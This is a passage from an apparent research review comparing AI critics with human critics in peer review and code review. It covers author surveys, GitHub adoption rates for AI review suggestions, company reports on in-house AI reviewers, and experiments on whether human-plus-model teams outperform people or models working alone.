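Authors in the life sciences were less impressed by AI reviews. Lemberger, Mastboim and Rechavi (2026), in *How do authors want to use AI for review?*, sent AI reviews to researchers whose manuscripts had already been through Review Commons, a service that arranges peer review independently of any journal. Of the 408 authors they contacted, 109 rated the AI and human feedback from 0 to 5 on seven qualities. Human feedback scored higher for being critical, detailed, constructive, insightful and evidence-based. The two scored about the same on clarity and politeness.

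The authors compared one AI review with the combined comments of several people, usually three. Three reviews normally contain more detail than one, whoever writes them. At AAAI, each questionnaire concerned a single review. Both surveys could therefore be right, because an AI review could be better than a typical human review and still worse than a full set of human reviews.

The AI tool also used an unusual format, a tree of the paper's claims with the gaps in the evidence listed under each. Lemberger and colleagues chose this format partly to make clear that a machine had produced the review. Authors used to ordinary reports may have rated the review lower because of its format or because it came from an AI. The researchers had interests on both sides, since two of them founded the company behind the tool and the third manages Review Commons. They treat the ratings as a rough guide to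 trends and show the averages only in a chart.

When the researchers asked about possible uses of AI review, respondents clearly favoured letting authors check their own work before submission. Helping human reviewers check their reports came second. Respondents showed little support for a journal that relied mainly on AI reviews, even with an editor in charge. One author wanted advance warning of the "stock critiques" that human reviewers might make.

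Leblanc and Picek (2026), in *To Trust or Not to Trust*, found a similar mixture of interest and caution at two small computer science venues. LifeCLEF runs competitions in which teams build systems to identify plants and animals, and CVWW is a regional workshop on computer vision. Each submission in the study received a labelled ChatGPT review, which played no part in the decision to accept it. The researchers got 56 usable responses, mostly from authors of accepted papers:

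| | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Found the AI review useful | 83.9% |
| Said it raised issues the human reviewers had not mentioned | 80.4% |
| Said human reviewers raised issues the AI had missed | about 82% |
| Used at least some of its feedback in the final paper | 82.1% |
| Reported minor inaccuracies in it | 51.8% |
| Reported clearly incorrect, misleading or irrelevant comments | 16.1% |

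More than half the authors also trusted the AI review less than the human ones. They could still use it because they knew their own papers and could often tell which suggestions were sound. An editor without that knowledge would have more trouble judging the suggestions.

The smaller survey's 80.4% is hard to compare with the 34.4% of AAAI authors who said that the AI had raised important points missing from the human reviews, because the smaller survey would have counted any point, even a missing comma. Using "at least some" feedback is also a low bar, since one trivial correction would be enough to meet it.

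Authors mainly complained that ChatGPT applied the wrong standards. Several LifeCLEF authors said it judged their competition reports by the standards of independent research papers. One CVWW paper got two accepts and a weak accept from its human reviewers, while ChatGPT's ratings averaged a weak reject. The paper's author said ChatGPT hugely amplified limitations that the paper had admitted.

The organisers' prompts were partly responsible. In tests, ChatGPT's first LifeCLEF reviews were too positive, so the organisers added the instruction "Act more like a Reviewer 2", a reference to the harsh referee of academic jokes. Several authors then found the reviews too strict. The CVWW prompt asked for the standards of a top conference. An AI reviewer's severity can therefore depend as much on a few words in its prompt as on the quality of the paper.

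### AI and human comments on real code

For code, researchers can look at what people did instead of asking for their opinions. Programmers usually propose a change as a pull request, which colleagues review before it becomes part of the main code. The website GitHub keeps a public record of many projects' review comments and the edits that followed.

Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, examined 278,790 review conversations from 300 GitHub projects. Some comments included replacement code that the programmer could accept directly. The researchers counted a suggestion as adopted if the programmer changed the line in question to something closer to the suggestion than to the original, and the change made it into the main code.

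| | AI reviewers | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Code suggestions | 88,011 | 25,673 |
| Adopted | 16.6% | 56.5% |
| Number adopted (calculated) | about 14,600 | about 14,500 |
| Number not adopted (calculated) | about 73,400 | about 11,200 |

Human reviewers' suggestions were more than three times as likely to be adopted as AI reviewers' suggestions. But AI reviewers made so many more that the two groups contributed almost the same number of adopted suggestions. AI reviewers also made over six times as many suggestions that were not adopted, which someone had to read or skip.

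The adoption rates don't measure how often each reviewer was right. A human reviewer may have the power to block the pull request, and ignoring a colleague is more awkward than ignoring a bot. People also know things about the project that the AI may not. When a human suggestion passed on such knowledge, for instance that somebody had renamed part of the code, programmers adopted it 76% of the time. Human reviewers also wrote replacement code in only 21% of the conversations they started, compared with 57% for AI reviewers, so they may have written it only when the fix was obvious.

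Zhong and colleagues studied 383 unadopted AI suggestions that had received a reply, to find out why programmers rejected them. The suggestion was incorrect in 28.7% of cases. In another 24.0%, the programmer fixed the problem in a different way, so the AI's criticism was useful even though its code was not. In 16.4%, the change was unnecessary or the code already dealt with the problem. These shares may not hold for all unadopted suggestions, because about 85% of conversations started by AI reviewers ended without a reply, and people may be more likely to reply when a comment is wrong.

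The gap between AI and human reviewers was much smaller at Atlassian, a software company that tested its own AI reviewer for a year on more than 1,900 internal projects. Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues (2026) report in *RovoDev Code Reviewer* that 38.7% of the AI's comments led to a code change, compared with 44.45% of human comments. The tool used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, so an unusually strong model doesn't explain the smaller gap.

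A likelier explanation is that Atlassian's programmers never saw many of the AI's weaker comments. A second model removed comments that did not fit the code. A third, trained on over 50,000 earlier comments to recognize which ones led to changes, removed those that programmers seemed likely to ignore. This saves time, but it could also remove correct warnings of a kind programmers tend to neglect.

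Having people screen AI comments may also work. *Large Language Models (LLMs) for Source Code Analysis* (2025) describes a study at the software organisation Mozilla and the games company Ubisoft in which human reviewers decided which AI comments to accept. The accepted comments prompted revisions as often as human-written ones did.

Atlassian also found that the number of human-written comments fell by 35.6% and the median time to complete a pull request by 30.8%. This is good if the AI had already made the same points, but less good if people reviewed the code less carefully because a machine had checked it. We can't tell which happened from the number of comments. AI reviewers also don't always save time. At the company in *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), the average time to close a pull request rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes, though the trend differed between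 projects.

### When a comment counts as a success

Published success rates for AI code reviewers range from 17% to 73%, largely because researchers count different things. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest figure, based on 54,713 AI comments on GitHub. It counted a comment as resolved if someone had marked the discussion as resolved, which takes one click and doesn't require changing the code.

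| Study | What the researchers counted | Share of AI comments |
|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Programmer adopted the suggested code | 16.6% |
| Zhong and colleagues | A related code change followed (human-written code) | 24.5% |
| Tantithamthavorn and colleagues | The comment led to a later code change | 38.7% |
| Trębacz and colleagues | Author addressed the comment with a code change | 52.7% |
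| Cynthia and colleagues | Somebody marked the discussion as resolved | 54.8% to 72.9% |

The first row covers only comments with replacement code. The range in the last row runs from OpenAI's Codex, the lowest, to GitHub's Copilot, the highest, with Cursor, another coding tool, at 67.2%. This isn't a fair ranking of the three, because Codex and Cursor mostly reported code that did not work properly, while Copilot also commented a great deal on documentation and style, and a programmer can accept a wording change in seconds.

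Counting resolved discussions can also understate how often programmers accept the AI's advice. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 unresolved discussions and found that programmers had accepted the advice in 114 of them without marking the discussion as resolved. In 112, the programmer had written the code that way on purpose, and in 67 the AI's suggestion was incorrect.

When researchers compare human and AI reviewers, using the same measure for both matters more than which measure they choose. Zhong and colleagues measured related code changes as well as adopted suggestions for both groups, and people led by 47.6% to 24.5% on human-written code. But even under a shared measure, human reviewers have an advantage when they are colleagues whose approval the programmer needs.

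### What AI companies report about their own reviewers

OpenAI and Anthropic both use AI reviewers on their own code. Neither has published a comparison with human comments on the same pull requests, so we can use their figures to judge whether the tools are useful but not whether they are better than people.

OpenAI deliberately lets its reviewer miss some bugs in order to raise fewer false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues explain the choice with a formula for the expected value of a comment:

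value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose that catching a bug saves an hour, checking a comment takes five minutes and a false alarm wastes another ten. A comment about a bug with an 80% chance of being right then saves an average of 48 − 5 − 2 = 41 minutes. A comment about a spelling mistake that is certain to be right but saves only two minutes has a net value of 2 − 5 = −3 minutes.

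Authors at OpenAI changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, often with help from Codex, which uses the same underlying model as the reviewer. If an author passes a comment straight to Codex, the figure partly measures whether two outputs of the same model agree.

Over 80% of reactions to the comments were positive, but people don't react to every comment. For example, *HalluJudge* (2026) reports feedback from Atlassian developers on only 557 of 2,000 AI comments.

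Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that the company's engineers marked less than 1% of the AI review tool's findings as incorrect. The tool uses several AI agents to look for bugs, then has them check one another's findings to remove false alarms. A review takes about 20 minutes and usually costs $15 to $25. In one case, the tool flagged a routine-looking one-line change that would have broken a service's authentication, and the engineer later said they wouldn't have caught it alone.

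The 1% figure probably underestimates how often the tool is wrong. An engineer who thinks a finding is mistaken can ignore it instead of marking it, and it then counts as correct. If engineers marked only one wrong finding in ten, a true error rate of 9% would appear as 0.9%. Engineers may also have believed some of the wrong findings.

Anthropic also says the share of its pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. This suggests human reviewers had been letting most changes through with little comment, which fits the company's complaint that many got only a quick skim. But some of those changes may have needed no comment, and the AI's own remarks presumably count towards the 54%.

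A better test of a code reviewer is how many bugs get past it. Trębacz and colleagues say they have seen fewer code changes at OpenAI that later need a bug fix, but they give no numbers, and better tools for writing code could have caused the same drop.

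## Human-plus-model teams against either alone

In most of the live uses just described, a person reads the model's critique before anybody acts on it. Team experiments test this arrangement by comparing a person working with a model against each working alone. Both comparisons matter, because if the team beats the person but not the model, its critiques don't justify continuing to pay the person.

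### Deleting and adding

A person can improve a model's critique by deleting false criticisms and adding faults the model missed. Suppose a program has ten real faults, and a model lists seven of them along with five that don't exist. A person working alone finds four and invents one. Given the model's list, the same person keeps six of the seven true criticisms, deletes four of the five false ones and adds one real fault.

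| Critic | Real faults | False criticisms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 4 | 1 | 40% | 80% |
| Model alone | 7 | 5 | 70% | 58% |
| Team, careful editing | 7 | 1 | 70% | 88% |
| Team, person accepts everything | 7 | 5 | 70% | 58% |
| Team, person deletes half at random | 3.5 | 2.5 | 35% | 58% |

A careful editor matches the model's recall with much higher precision. A person who accepts everything passes on the model's critique unchanged. Deleting half the model's points at random is worse than leaving the critique alone, because it halves recall without improving precision.

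Deleting criticisms raises precision only if the person deletes a larger share of the false ones than of the true ones. The team's recall exceeds the model's only if the person adds more real faults to the critique than they delete. The careful editor adds one and deletes one, so the team's recall is the same as the model's.

### Summaries with eight suggestions

In 2022, models were still worse critics than contractors but could already help contractors write critiques. Saunders and colleagues asked contractors to write as many criticisms of a summary as they could think of. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight criticisms by the model, sorted by how helpful the model predicted they would be, and could click a button to copy one into their own list.

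Contractors with a model's help found about 50% more faults than those without it and took only slightly longer. They were also stricter. Unassisted contractors criticised 54% of the model-written summaries and rated them 5.6 out of 7 on average, while assisted contractors criticised 78% and rated them 4.9.

People might simply have accepted plausible nonsense. To check, the researchers had contractors write deliberately misleading summaries, each with a flaw that was hard to spot, and record what the flaw was. The writers later checked whether other contractors had found it and judged whether each criticism was valid:

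| Misleading summaries | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors who found the intended flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Criticisms the writer judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

The first row is the strongest evidence because the flaw was known in advance. The share of criticisms that were valid barely changed, but the total number of criticisms rose, so the number of invalid ones also rose, from roughly 0.2 to 0.4 per summary.

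Assisted contractors copied most of their criticisms from the model and edited only 15.3% of those. They copied about as many as unassisted contractors wrote from scratch. If their total was 50% higher, they wrote only about half as many criticisms of their own as unassisted contractors did. Some may have clicked on a suggestion because it was quicker than typing a fault they had already noticed, and others may have stopped looking for faults themselves.

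Saunders and colleagues did not test the model alone in this experiment, so it shows that a model can help people, but not that people with a model's help do better than the model alone.

### CriticGPT's teams

McAleese and colleagues compared human-model teams with humans alone and the model alone. Contractors on the teams started with CriticGPT's comments already filled in. They often left a comment unchanged or deleted it, but less often reworded one or added their own.

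The teams' critiques were much more complete than those of contractors alone, but no more complete than CriticGPT's. They contained fewer nitpicks and invented problems than CriticGPT's, but more than unassisted contractors' critiques did. The comparison with CriticGPT is roughly as expected, since a team that deletes a lot and adds little should gain precision but not recall.

On natural bugs, raters preferred the team's critique to an unassisted contractor's 60.4% of the time, and preferred CriticGPT's critique to the contractor's 62.8% of the time. If their choices followed the Elo formula, CriticGPT alone would beat the team about 53% of the time, which is close enough to even that the difference could be due to chance.

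McAleese and colleagues stress that the teams balanced thoroughness and false claims better than CriticGPT did at any setting. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) cites the same result as a case in which the team could not exceed the AI's own performance. Both descriptions are fair, because the first concerns the trade-off between thoroughness and false claims, while the second fits completeness and overall preference.

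It is still odd that raters didn't prefer the team's critiques if those were as complete as CriticGPT's and contained fewer false claims. Perhaps the contractors also deleted useful comments, or the raters cared less about false claims than the instructions told them to.

The raters also came from the same group as the contractors who deleted claims from CriticGPT's critiques. Suppose most contractors wrongly believe a certain library function is safe. CriticGPT warns about it, the contractor on the team deletes the warning, and a rater then counts one fewer invented problem in the team's critique. The measured fall in false claims could therefore include some true criticisms that contractors wrongly rejected. I expect this is a small part of the effect, since many of CriticGPT's invented problems are easy to check, but we can't tell from the ratings how small.

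### Looking where the model looks

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, offer a reason people add so little. They had 29 developers review small programs containing planted problems, such as a converter that used base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal numbers. The developers did some reviews without help, started others from a review by ChatGPT (then running GPT-4), and started the rest from a review that listed every planted problem. The researchers had written this last kind themselves but presented it as automatic.

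| | No AI review | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of problems reported | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted problems found (median) | 50% | 50% | usually 100% |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |

Developers who had ChatGPT's review wrote longer reviews but did not find more of the planted problems. The extra problems in their reviews were mostly minor. They also concentrated on the lines ChatGPT mentioned, while unassisted developers covered a wider range of lines and differed more from one another.

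ChatGPT's own reviews contained 42% of the planted problems on average. If a developer finds half of the problems and ChatGPT independently finds 42%, the two lists together should cover

1 − (1 − 0.50) × (1 − 0.42) = 71%

The real teams found 50%. The calculation is rough because it mixes a median with an average and assumes that the two find problems independently. But even a modest difference between the lists should have put the teams above 50% if developers had searched as hard as they did alone, so the developers probably searched less in teams.

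Developers kept 89% of ChatGPT's points and nearly all of the points in the complete review. Accepting every point was the right choice with the complete review, but developers could not easily tell which kind of review they had been given. Neither kind saved them time, because they had to check each comment against the code.

Tufano and colleagues suggest showing reviewers the AI review only after they have submitted their own comments. Reviewers would then search the whole program before the model could narrow their attention. This takes more work, because every reviewer has to do the first search.

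### Feedback on the human review

The ICLR machine-learning conference tried that order in 2025 but gave the model a different job. Reviewers wrote their reviews, and an AI system then commented on them. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment and was later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

The researchers randomly selected about half of the conference's 44,831 reviews for feedback. The system, built on Claude Sonnet 3.5, looked for vague criticisms, questions already answered in the paper and unprofessional remarks. The researchers designed it not to suggest new criticisms. Reviewers received its comments privately about an hour after submitting and could ignore them.

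Reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback and 9.4% of those in the control group, so the feedback probably prompted revisions to about 17 in every 100 reviews that received it. The researchers estimate that reviewers adopted 12,222 suggestions, fewer than one in five of those the system made.

One reviewer asked, "How is the performance on Llama?", referring to a family of language models. The system flagged that the paper already had a table of results for Llama 2. The reviewer then asked about Llama 3 instead, a question the paper had not answered.

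Two AI researchers compared original and revised reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version in 89% of 100 cases. This figure is a poor measure of the feedback's average effect because the sample included only reviews whose authors had accepted more than 60% of the suggestions, and most recipients changed nothing. Among all reviews selected for feedback, average length grew by 14 words more than in the control group. Papers with at least one selected review had an acceptance rate of 32.3%, compared with 30.8% for the rest, a difference that could be due to chance.

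The experiment shows that a model can get people to make their criticisms clearer. It can't show whether the reviewers got better at finding faults, since nobody checked their criticisms against the papers' real faults. The system rarely corrected misunderstandings, because the researchers required it to be certain and to quote the passage that proved the reviewer wrong.

Letting reviewers use language models for help with reading and writing seems to change their verdicts very little. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Some reviewers were randomly assigned to a total ban on language models, and others to a policy that allowed them for understanding papers and polishing text, but not for criticism. Acceptance rates were 27.0% and 26.5%, and average scores were almost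 identical. Reviews under the looser policy were 5.5% to 7% longer.

In a survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a model, and 36.5% of those under the looser policy admitted at least one forbidden use. The experiment therefore compares two policies, not reviewers with and without AI, and some reviews may have contained criticisms that a model suggested.

### When a person adds something

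Experiments on other tasks suggest that CriticGPT's teams did about as well as one should expect. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They report the results as Hedges' g, which is almost the same as Cohen's d:

| Comparison | Hedges' g |
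|---|---|
| Team against person alone | +0.64 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where the person was better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than the person | −0.54 |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the team did worse than the stronger of the two alone. One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 69%. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI.

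The average may not carry over directly to critiques. About 85% of the results came from tasks in which people chose from a fixed set of answers, and teams showed a loss on those tasks. They showed a gain on tasks that involved creating something, though it could have been due to chance. Editing a critique involves both choosing which comments to delete and creating new ones. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Confirmation bias* that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no clear overall loss.

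In Anthropic's 2022 study of scalable oversight, people who talked to a model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model did alone. Recchia and colleagues are sceptical that this happened because people cross-examined the model and caught its mistakes. When they reanalysed the factual questions, people who went beyond one exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Some of the gain could instead come from people answering when they knew the answer and otherwise trusting the model, a strategy that works only while people know things the model doesn't.

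A Google DeepMind experiment shows how a weaker human judge can still help. Jain and colleagues had people and an AI system check the factual accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. The AI system also estimated its confidence in each judgment, so the researchers could send people only the sentences with low confidence estimates.

| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Individual people | 75.1% |
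| Majority vote of several people | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI when confident, people's majority vote otherwise | 89.3% |
| The same, with people shown evidence the AI had found | 91.3% |

People judged only 280 sentences in the last two rows. The AI was right on 60.5% of those and the unassisted majority on 71.3%, so the gain is about 30 sentences, or 1.6% of the total. Jain and colleagues chose the confidence cut-off after seeing which values worked best, so the gain might be slightly smaller on new sentences.

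The kind of help people saw made a large difference. With only search results and quotations from web pages, they did better than unaided people when the AI's verdict was right and no worse when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict improved their performance further when the verdict was right, but made them significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong. A critique is closer to the second kind of help, because it gives the reader a verdict and an argument for it. Quoting the relevant code or passage may reduce the risk of misleading readers by giving them something to check.

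The benefit also disappeared with practice. When the same pool of people had more experience, their individual accuracy without help rose to 82.7%. Evidence from the AI no longer made a significant difference, and showing people the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

Results from other kinds of checking are similarly mixed. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked court papers filed against debtors who had not responded. An AI assistant that supplied citations raised their accuracy by 6.0% and cut the time per requirement by over 25%. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), experts marked brief awakenings in sleep recordings. Teams typically did no better than the AI alone at marking individual awakenings, and one expert accepted many of the AI's false alarms. But teams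 that used an explainable AI as a quality check often beat the AI alone on the total counts that matter to doctors.

People can sometimes choose well between answers even when they aren't good at the task themselves. In the quiz-like experiment in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people alone answered just over a third of the questions correctly, and a randomly chosen AI answered a little over half correctly. Teams reached 81.7%, and only 7.7% of their final answers differed from both answers the AIs offered. This supports the idea behind critiques, that checking an answer can be easier than finding one, at least where people can compare two answers.

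### Fewer false claims to delete

CriticGPT's teams gained mainly by deleting, so a model that makes fewer false claims leaves them less to gain. Let p be the model's precision, a the share of true criticisms that the person wrongly deletes, and b the share of false ones that they rightly delete. Editing removes more false criticisms than true ones only if

p < b / (a + b)

The careful editor in the first example deletes one in seven true criticisms and four in five false ones, so editing removes more false criticisms than true ones only if the model's precision is below about 85%. The model's precision was 58%, and editing helped a great deal. If the model had instead listed nine real faults and one false one, the same editor would delete an average of about 1.3 true criticisms and 0.8 false ones.

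Current models are near that limit on scientific papers. In the Carnegie Mellon study of *Nature* reviews, experts marked 82% to 86% of the AI criticisms correct. How often those experts agreed gives a rough idea of what an expert editor would do. Out of every 100 AI criticisms, a second expert would delete about seven that the first had marked wrong and about six that the first had marked right. This would raise precision from about 86% to 92% but remove about one good criticism in fourteen.

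This estimate is probably too pessimistic about experts, because it treats the first expert's marks as correct. An editor might also accept the loss if a false criticism does more harm than a missing one. Still, the margin is much smaller than in the example.

The person's additions may also be less accurate than the model's. In King and Worthington's study, human reviewers' claims were wrong roughly three times as often as Claude's. A reviewer with that error rate could make the team's critique more complete but less accurate than Claude's alone.

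Having a person delete a model's bad comments should remain useful with weaker models or careless prompts. Furtmann and Gerard (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, gave language models excerpts from methods sections and found that the models often recommended revising sound ones. The rate varied by company and between the consumer product and the programming interface. Alharbi found that the two models in that study described figures they had not been given. A person with the paper open could delete those comments in seconds.

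With the strongest models, a person's value will depend more on what they can add. In the mathematical model in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026), if a person perfectly combines the AI's evidence with their own, the team is at least as accurate as either alone, and strictly more accurate unless the AI already has all of the person's evidence. The physicist who knows that CERN keeps certain analysis details internal has evidence that GPT-5.2 apparently lacked. A reviewer who has read only the same manuscript as the model may have much less to add.

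People don't combine evidence perfectly. They may treat the model's agreement as independent confirmation when they and the model have relied on the same misleading graph. They can also trust the model too little. In one dataset the paper analyses, AI help raised workers' accuracy by 21 percentage points, even though they gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight they should have.

One way to avoid both errors is to collect the judgements separately and combine them by a fixed rule. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups of people and AI systems did better than groups of only people or only AI systems, because people and AI systems made different mistakes. Diagnoses are easier to combine than critiques, since two doctors who name the same disease agree. With critiques,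 somebody has to decide which criticisms match and whether to keep a criticism that only one critic made.

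## Which humans the models were compared with

Whether a model critiques better than people depends a good deal on which people it is compared with. The human critics in these studies range from contractors checking small programs to academics whom a Harvard service paid well for a careful review. In the table, "not stated" means that the main description of the study omits the detail.

| Study | Human critics | Time and pay | Tools | What the model had that they lacked |
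|---|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese and colleagues (code) | Contractors from the group that rated answers for ChatGPT's training | Median of about 50 minutes; paid, rate not stated | Could run code and look up manuals | Training on bugs from the same group; a search through 28 candidate critiques |
| Brian and colleagues (clinical trials) | 607 BMJ reviewers from a 2008 test | Nearly two hours on average | Their own | Possibly a clearer task; 18 more years of writing about such errors |
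| Kim and colleagues (*Nature* journals) | The journals' own reviewers, up to three per paper | Not stated | Their own | Knowledge of later research; a request for significant problems only |
| King and Worthington (academic drafts) | Academics whom specialists in the field picked | Time not stated; well paid, amount not stated | Their own, plus supplementary files the model did not get | A purpose-written prompt and web search, in the tuned condition |
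| Biswas and colleagues (AI conference papers) | Volunteer conference reviewers | Time not stated; volunteers | Their own | A separate pass over each of five aspects, then a check of the draft |

### The contractors who lost to CriticGPT

McAleese and colleagues describe their human critics in unusual detail. The critics were contractors who reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code, consult reference manuals and decline any task. They declined only 4% of tasks, typically because a task was broken or not in English, so they seem to have rarely declined one because the program used an unfamiliar library.

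After reading the contractors' critiques, the researchers attributed most of the reason they did worse than the models to three causes, in this order: the contractors wrote shorter reviews, they sometimes lacked the knowledge a task needed (of a particular library, for example), and some of the planted bugs were hard to spot.

This ranking, which is a judgement rather than a measurement, puts short reviews ahead of missing knowledge. Fifty minutes is a long time for one small program, so most contractors probably didn't run out of time. They may have stopped once they had found something that looked like the problem. CriticGPT could not stop so early, because its search made it keep commenting on new passages. Asking contractors for at least four comments on every program would test this explanation. If they then caught many more bugs, much of the models' lead would come from the instructions.

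Where reviewers miss errors because they lack knowledge, hiring people who have it would help. A contractor who has never used an encryption library may not know that a program should check the tag that comes with an encrypted message, while someone who maintains the library would probably notice the missing check at once. McAleese and colleagues accept that it is "surely possible to find some people that could outperform current models" (those of 2024). They defend their contractors as representative of the people who did this work for OpenAI, not as the best available.

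Task difficulty explains less of the gap between the contractors and the models than it seems to. Both reviewed the same code, so a hard bug should lower both scores. It widens the gap only if it is harder for people than for models. The rule for planting bugs favored ones that were hard for models, since contractors were supposed to keep only bugs that a model had missed at least once.

### How the conditions tilt the result

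Humans normally do better in these comparisons when they have more expertise, but "expert" is an imprecise term. Someone with five years of Python experience may have spent them building websites. "Conference reviewer" is just as imprecise, because the pool of reviewers changes. AAAI-26 needed more than 28,000 committee members, nearly three times as many as the year before, and Biswas and colleagues say that such growth forces organisers to recruit potentially less experienced reviewers. The AI reviews that did well in their survey were therefore compared with the work of a stretched committee, and might have looked less impressive beside reviews from a smaller conference that could be more selective.

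More time also helps people, as long as they use it. Kim and colleagues note that reviewers short of time often skip tasks like inspecting a paper's code or checking its claims against other papers. A comparison with busy reviewers counts these omissions as human failures, although the same people might do the work well if they had more time. But the BMJ's reviewers spent nearly two hours per paper and still found only about a quarter of the planted errors, so lack of time is probably not the only reason reviewers miss errors.

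Pay should have a similar effect by encouraging effort, but the evidence that it closes the gap is weak. Harvard's reviewers earned a good fee and might also get a chance to submit a paper of their own. Asked whether they would recommend the service to colleagues, the median author gave it 10 out of 10, but the AI reviews still won nearly every comparison.

What reviewers are paid for may matter more than how much they are paid. A flat fee rewards a reviewer for finishing, while a bonus for each confirmed fault rewards searching. A bonus can also encourage long lists of doubtful complaints, so it would need a deduction for false ones. CriticGPT's training included something like this incentive, because it raised the model's scores on contractors' ratings. McAleese and colleagues mention no such bonus for the contractors.

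Instructions can favour either the models or the humans. They probably lowered the scores of the BMJ's reviewers, who didn't know about the planted errors, and of the *Nature* reviewers, who were free to mention typos. King and Worthington avoided most of this problem in their matched condition by giving both sides the same guidelines.

The advantage in tools has shifted from humans to models. In the CriticGPT experiment, the contractors could run the code and the model could only read it, but the model still did better. By 2025, the AAAI system could run Python and search the web. Human reviewers could have done both, but rerunning an analysis would have taken time from their other work.

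Reviewers may also have a language model available. If they quietly use it, the "human" reviews are partly AI reviews, and the measured difference between human and AI reviews shrinks, whichever side is ahead. King and Worthington believe that people wrote all the human reviews in their study, because many date from before ChatGPT and neither the quality nor the style changed over the years. Organisers of recent conferences can't be as confident, because reviewers have begun to use AI against explicit guidance, as Biswas and colleagues acknowledge.

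### The same model with two opponents

The Carnegie Mellon study of *Nature* reviews shows how much the choice of person can matter, because Kim and colleagues compared each model with both the top-rated and the lowest-rated human reviewer of the same papers. These are the results for Gemini 3.0 Pro:

| Measure | Against the top-rated human | Against the lowest-rated human |
|---|---|---|
| Criticisms that were correct | 10 points behind | 3 points ahead, could be chance |
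| Criticisms that passed all three tests | 2 points ahead, could be chance | 14 points ahead |

Gemini's reviews are the same in both columns. A study could have found a clear win for the model if it had recruited only people like the lowest-rated reviewers, but a tie, or a loss on correctness, with only people like the top-rated ones.

The two groups of human reviewers differed by 12 points on the combined measure, about the same as GPT-5.2's lead over the top-rated reviewers, which is the study's best-known result. The human reviews ranged from 1 criticism to 72.

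The top-rated reviewer is harder to beat than it sounds, because an expert picked the best human reviewer of each paper, usually from three. Some of these reviewers were the best available, and others were probably picked partly because the expert happened to agree with them. Kim and colleagues report each model separately instead of letting the expert pick the best of the three AI reviews of each paper, so only the human side benefits from selection.

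### One reviewer against a panel

Most of these studies compare a model with one person at a time, though journals and conferences usually rely on several reviewers. If three reviewers each independently find 40% of the faults, together they find about 78% (1 − 0.6³).

Real reviewers do worse than this, because they tend to notice the same obvious faults. Suppose that half the faults are easy, and each reviewer notices 70% of those, while the other half are hard, and each reviewer notices only 10%. The average reviewer still finds 40%, but extra reviewers add less:

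| Reviewers | All faults equally hard to find | Half easy, half hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 64% | 55% |
| 3 | 78% | 62% |
| 5 | 92% | 70% |

A model that finds 60% of the faults easily beats any one of these people, but three of them together find more than it does in either column. The panel's false criticisms also add up, so an author or editor has more to read and reject. Still, an editor who is thinking of replacing a panel with a model needs to know how the two compare.

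Models also get more than one attempt. The program behind CriticGPT chose from 28 candidate critiques of each piece of code. To match this with people, OpenAI would have needed 28 contractors to review each piece of code for fifty minutes each, more than 23 hours of work in total, and then someone to choose the best review.

Choosing one critique is less effective than combining them all. If three independent drafts each have a 40% chance of catching a bug, a program that always picks a successful draft when there is one has a 78% chance of catching it, the same as the panel. A program that picks at random has only a 40% chance. CriticGPT's reward model picked better than chance but not perfectly, and many of the 28 candidates shared an opening, so they were far from independent. The search can't fully explain why the contractors did worse, because ChatGPT also beat them on planted bugs,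 apparently without a search.

### Equal time, equal cost or best against best

None of these contests is fair in every sense, and the right way to even them up depends on what one wants to know.

Giving a model and a person equal time makes sense only where speed matters, such as when a program has to warn a user before running a risky command. If both had two minutes to critique a scientific paper, the model would almost always do better, because the person wouldn't have time to finish reading it. It is often more useful to compare critiques of similar length, as King and Worthington did in one of their checks, so that readers spend about the same time on each.

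Equal cost is the natural standard for a company or journal with a fixed budget. If a contractor charges $60 an hour, a fifty-minute critique costs $50. The AAAI system reviewed papers for under $1 each, so $50 would buy at least fifty of its reviews. Anthropic's code reviewer usually costs $15 to $25 per review, so $50 would buy two or three. But fifty reviews from one system would repeat each other a great deal, and somebody would have to sort through them.

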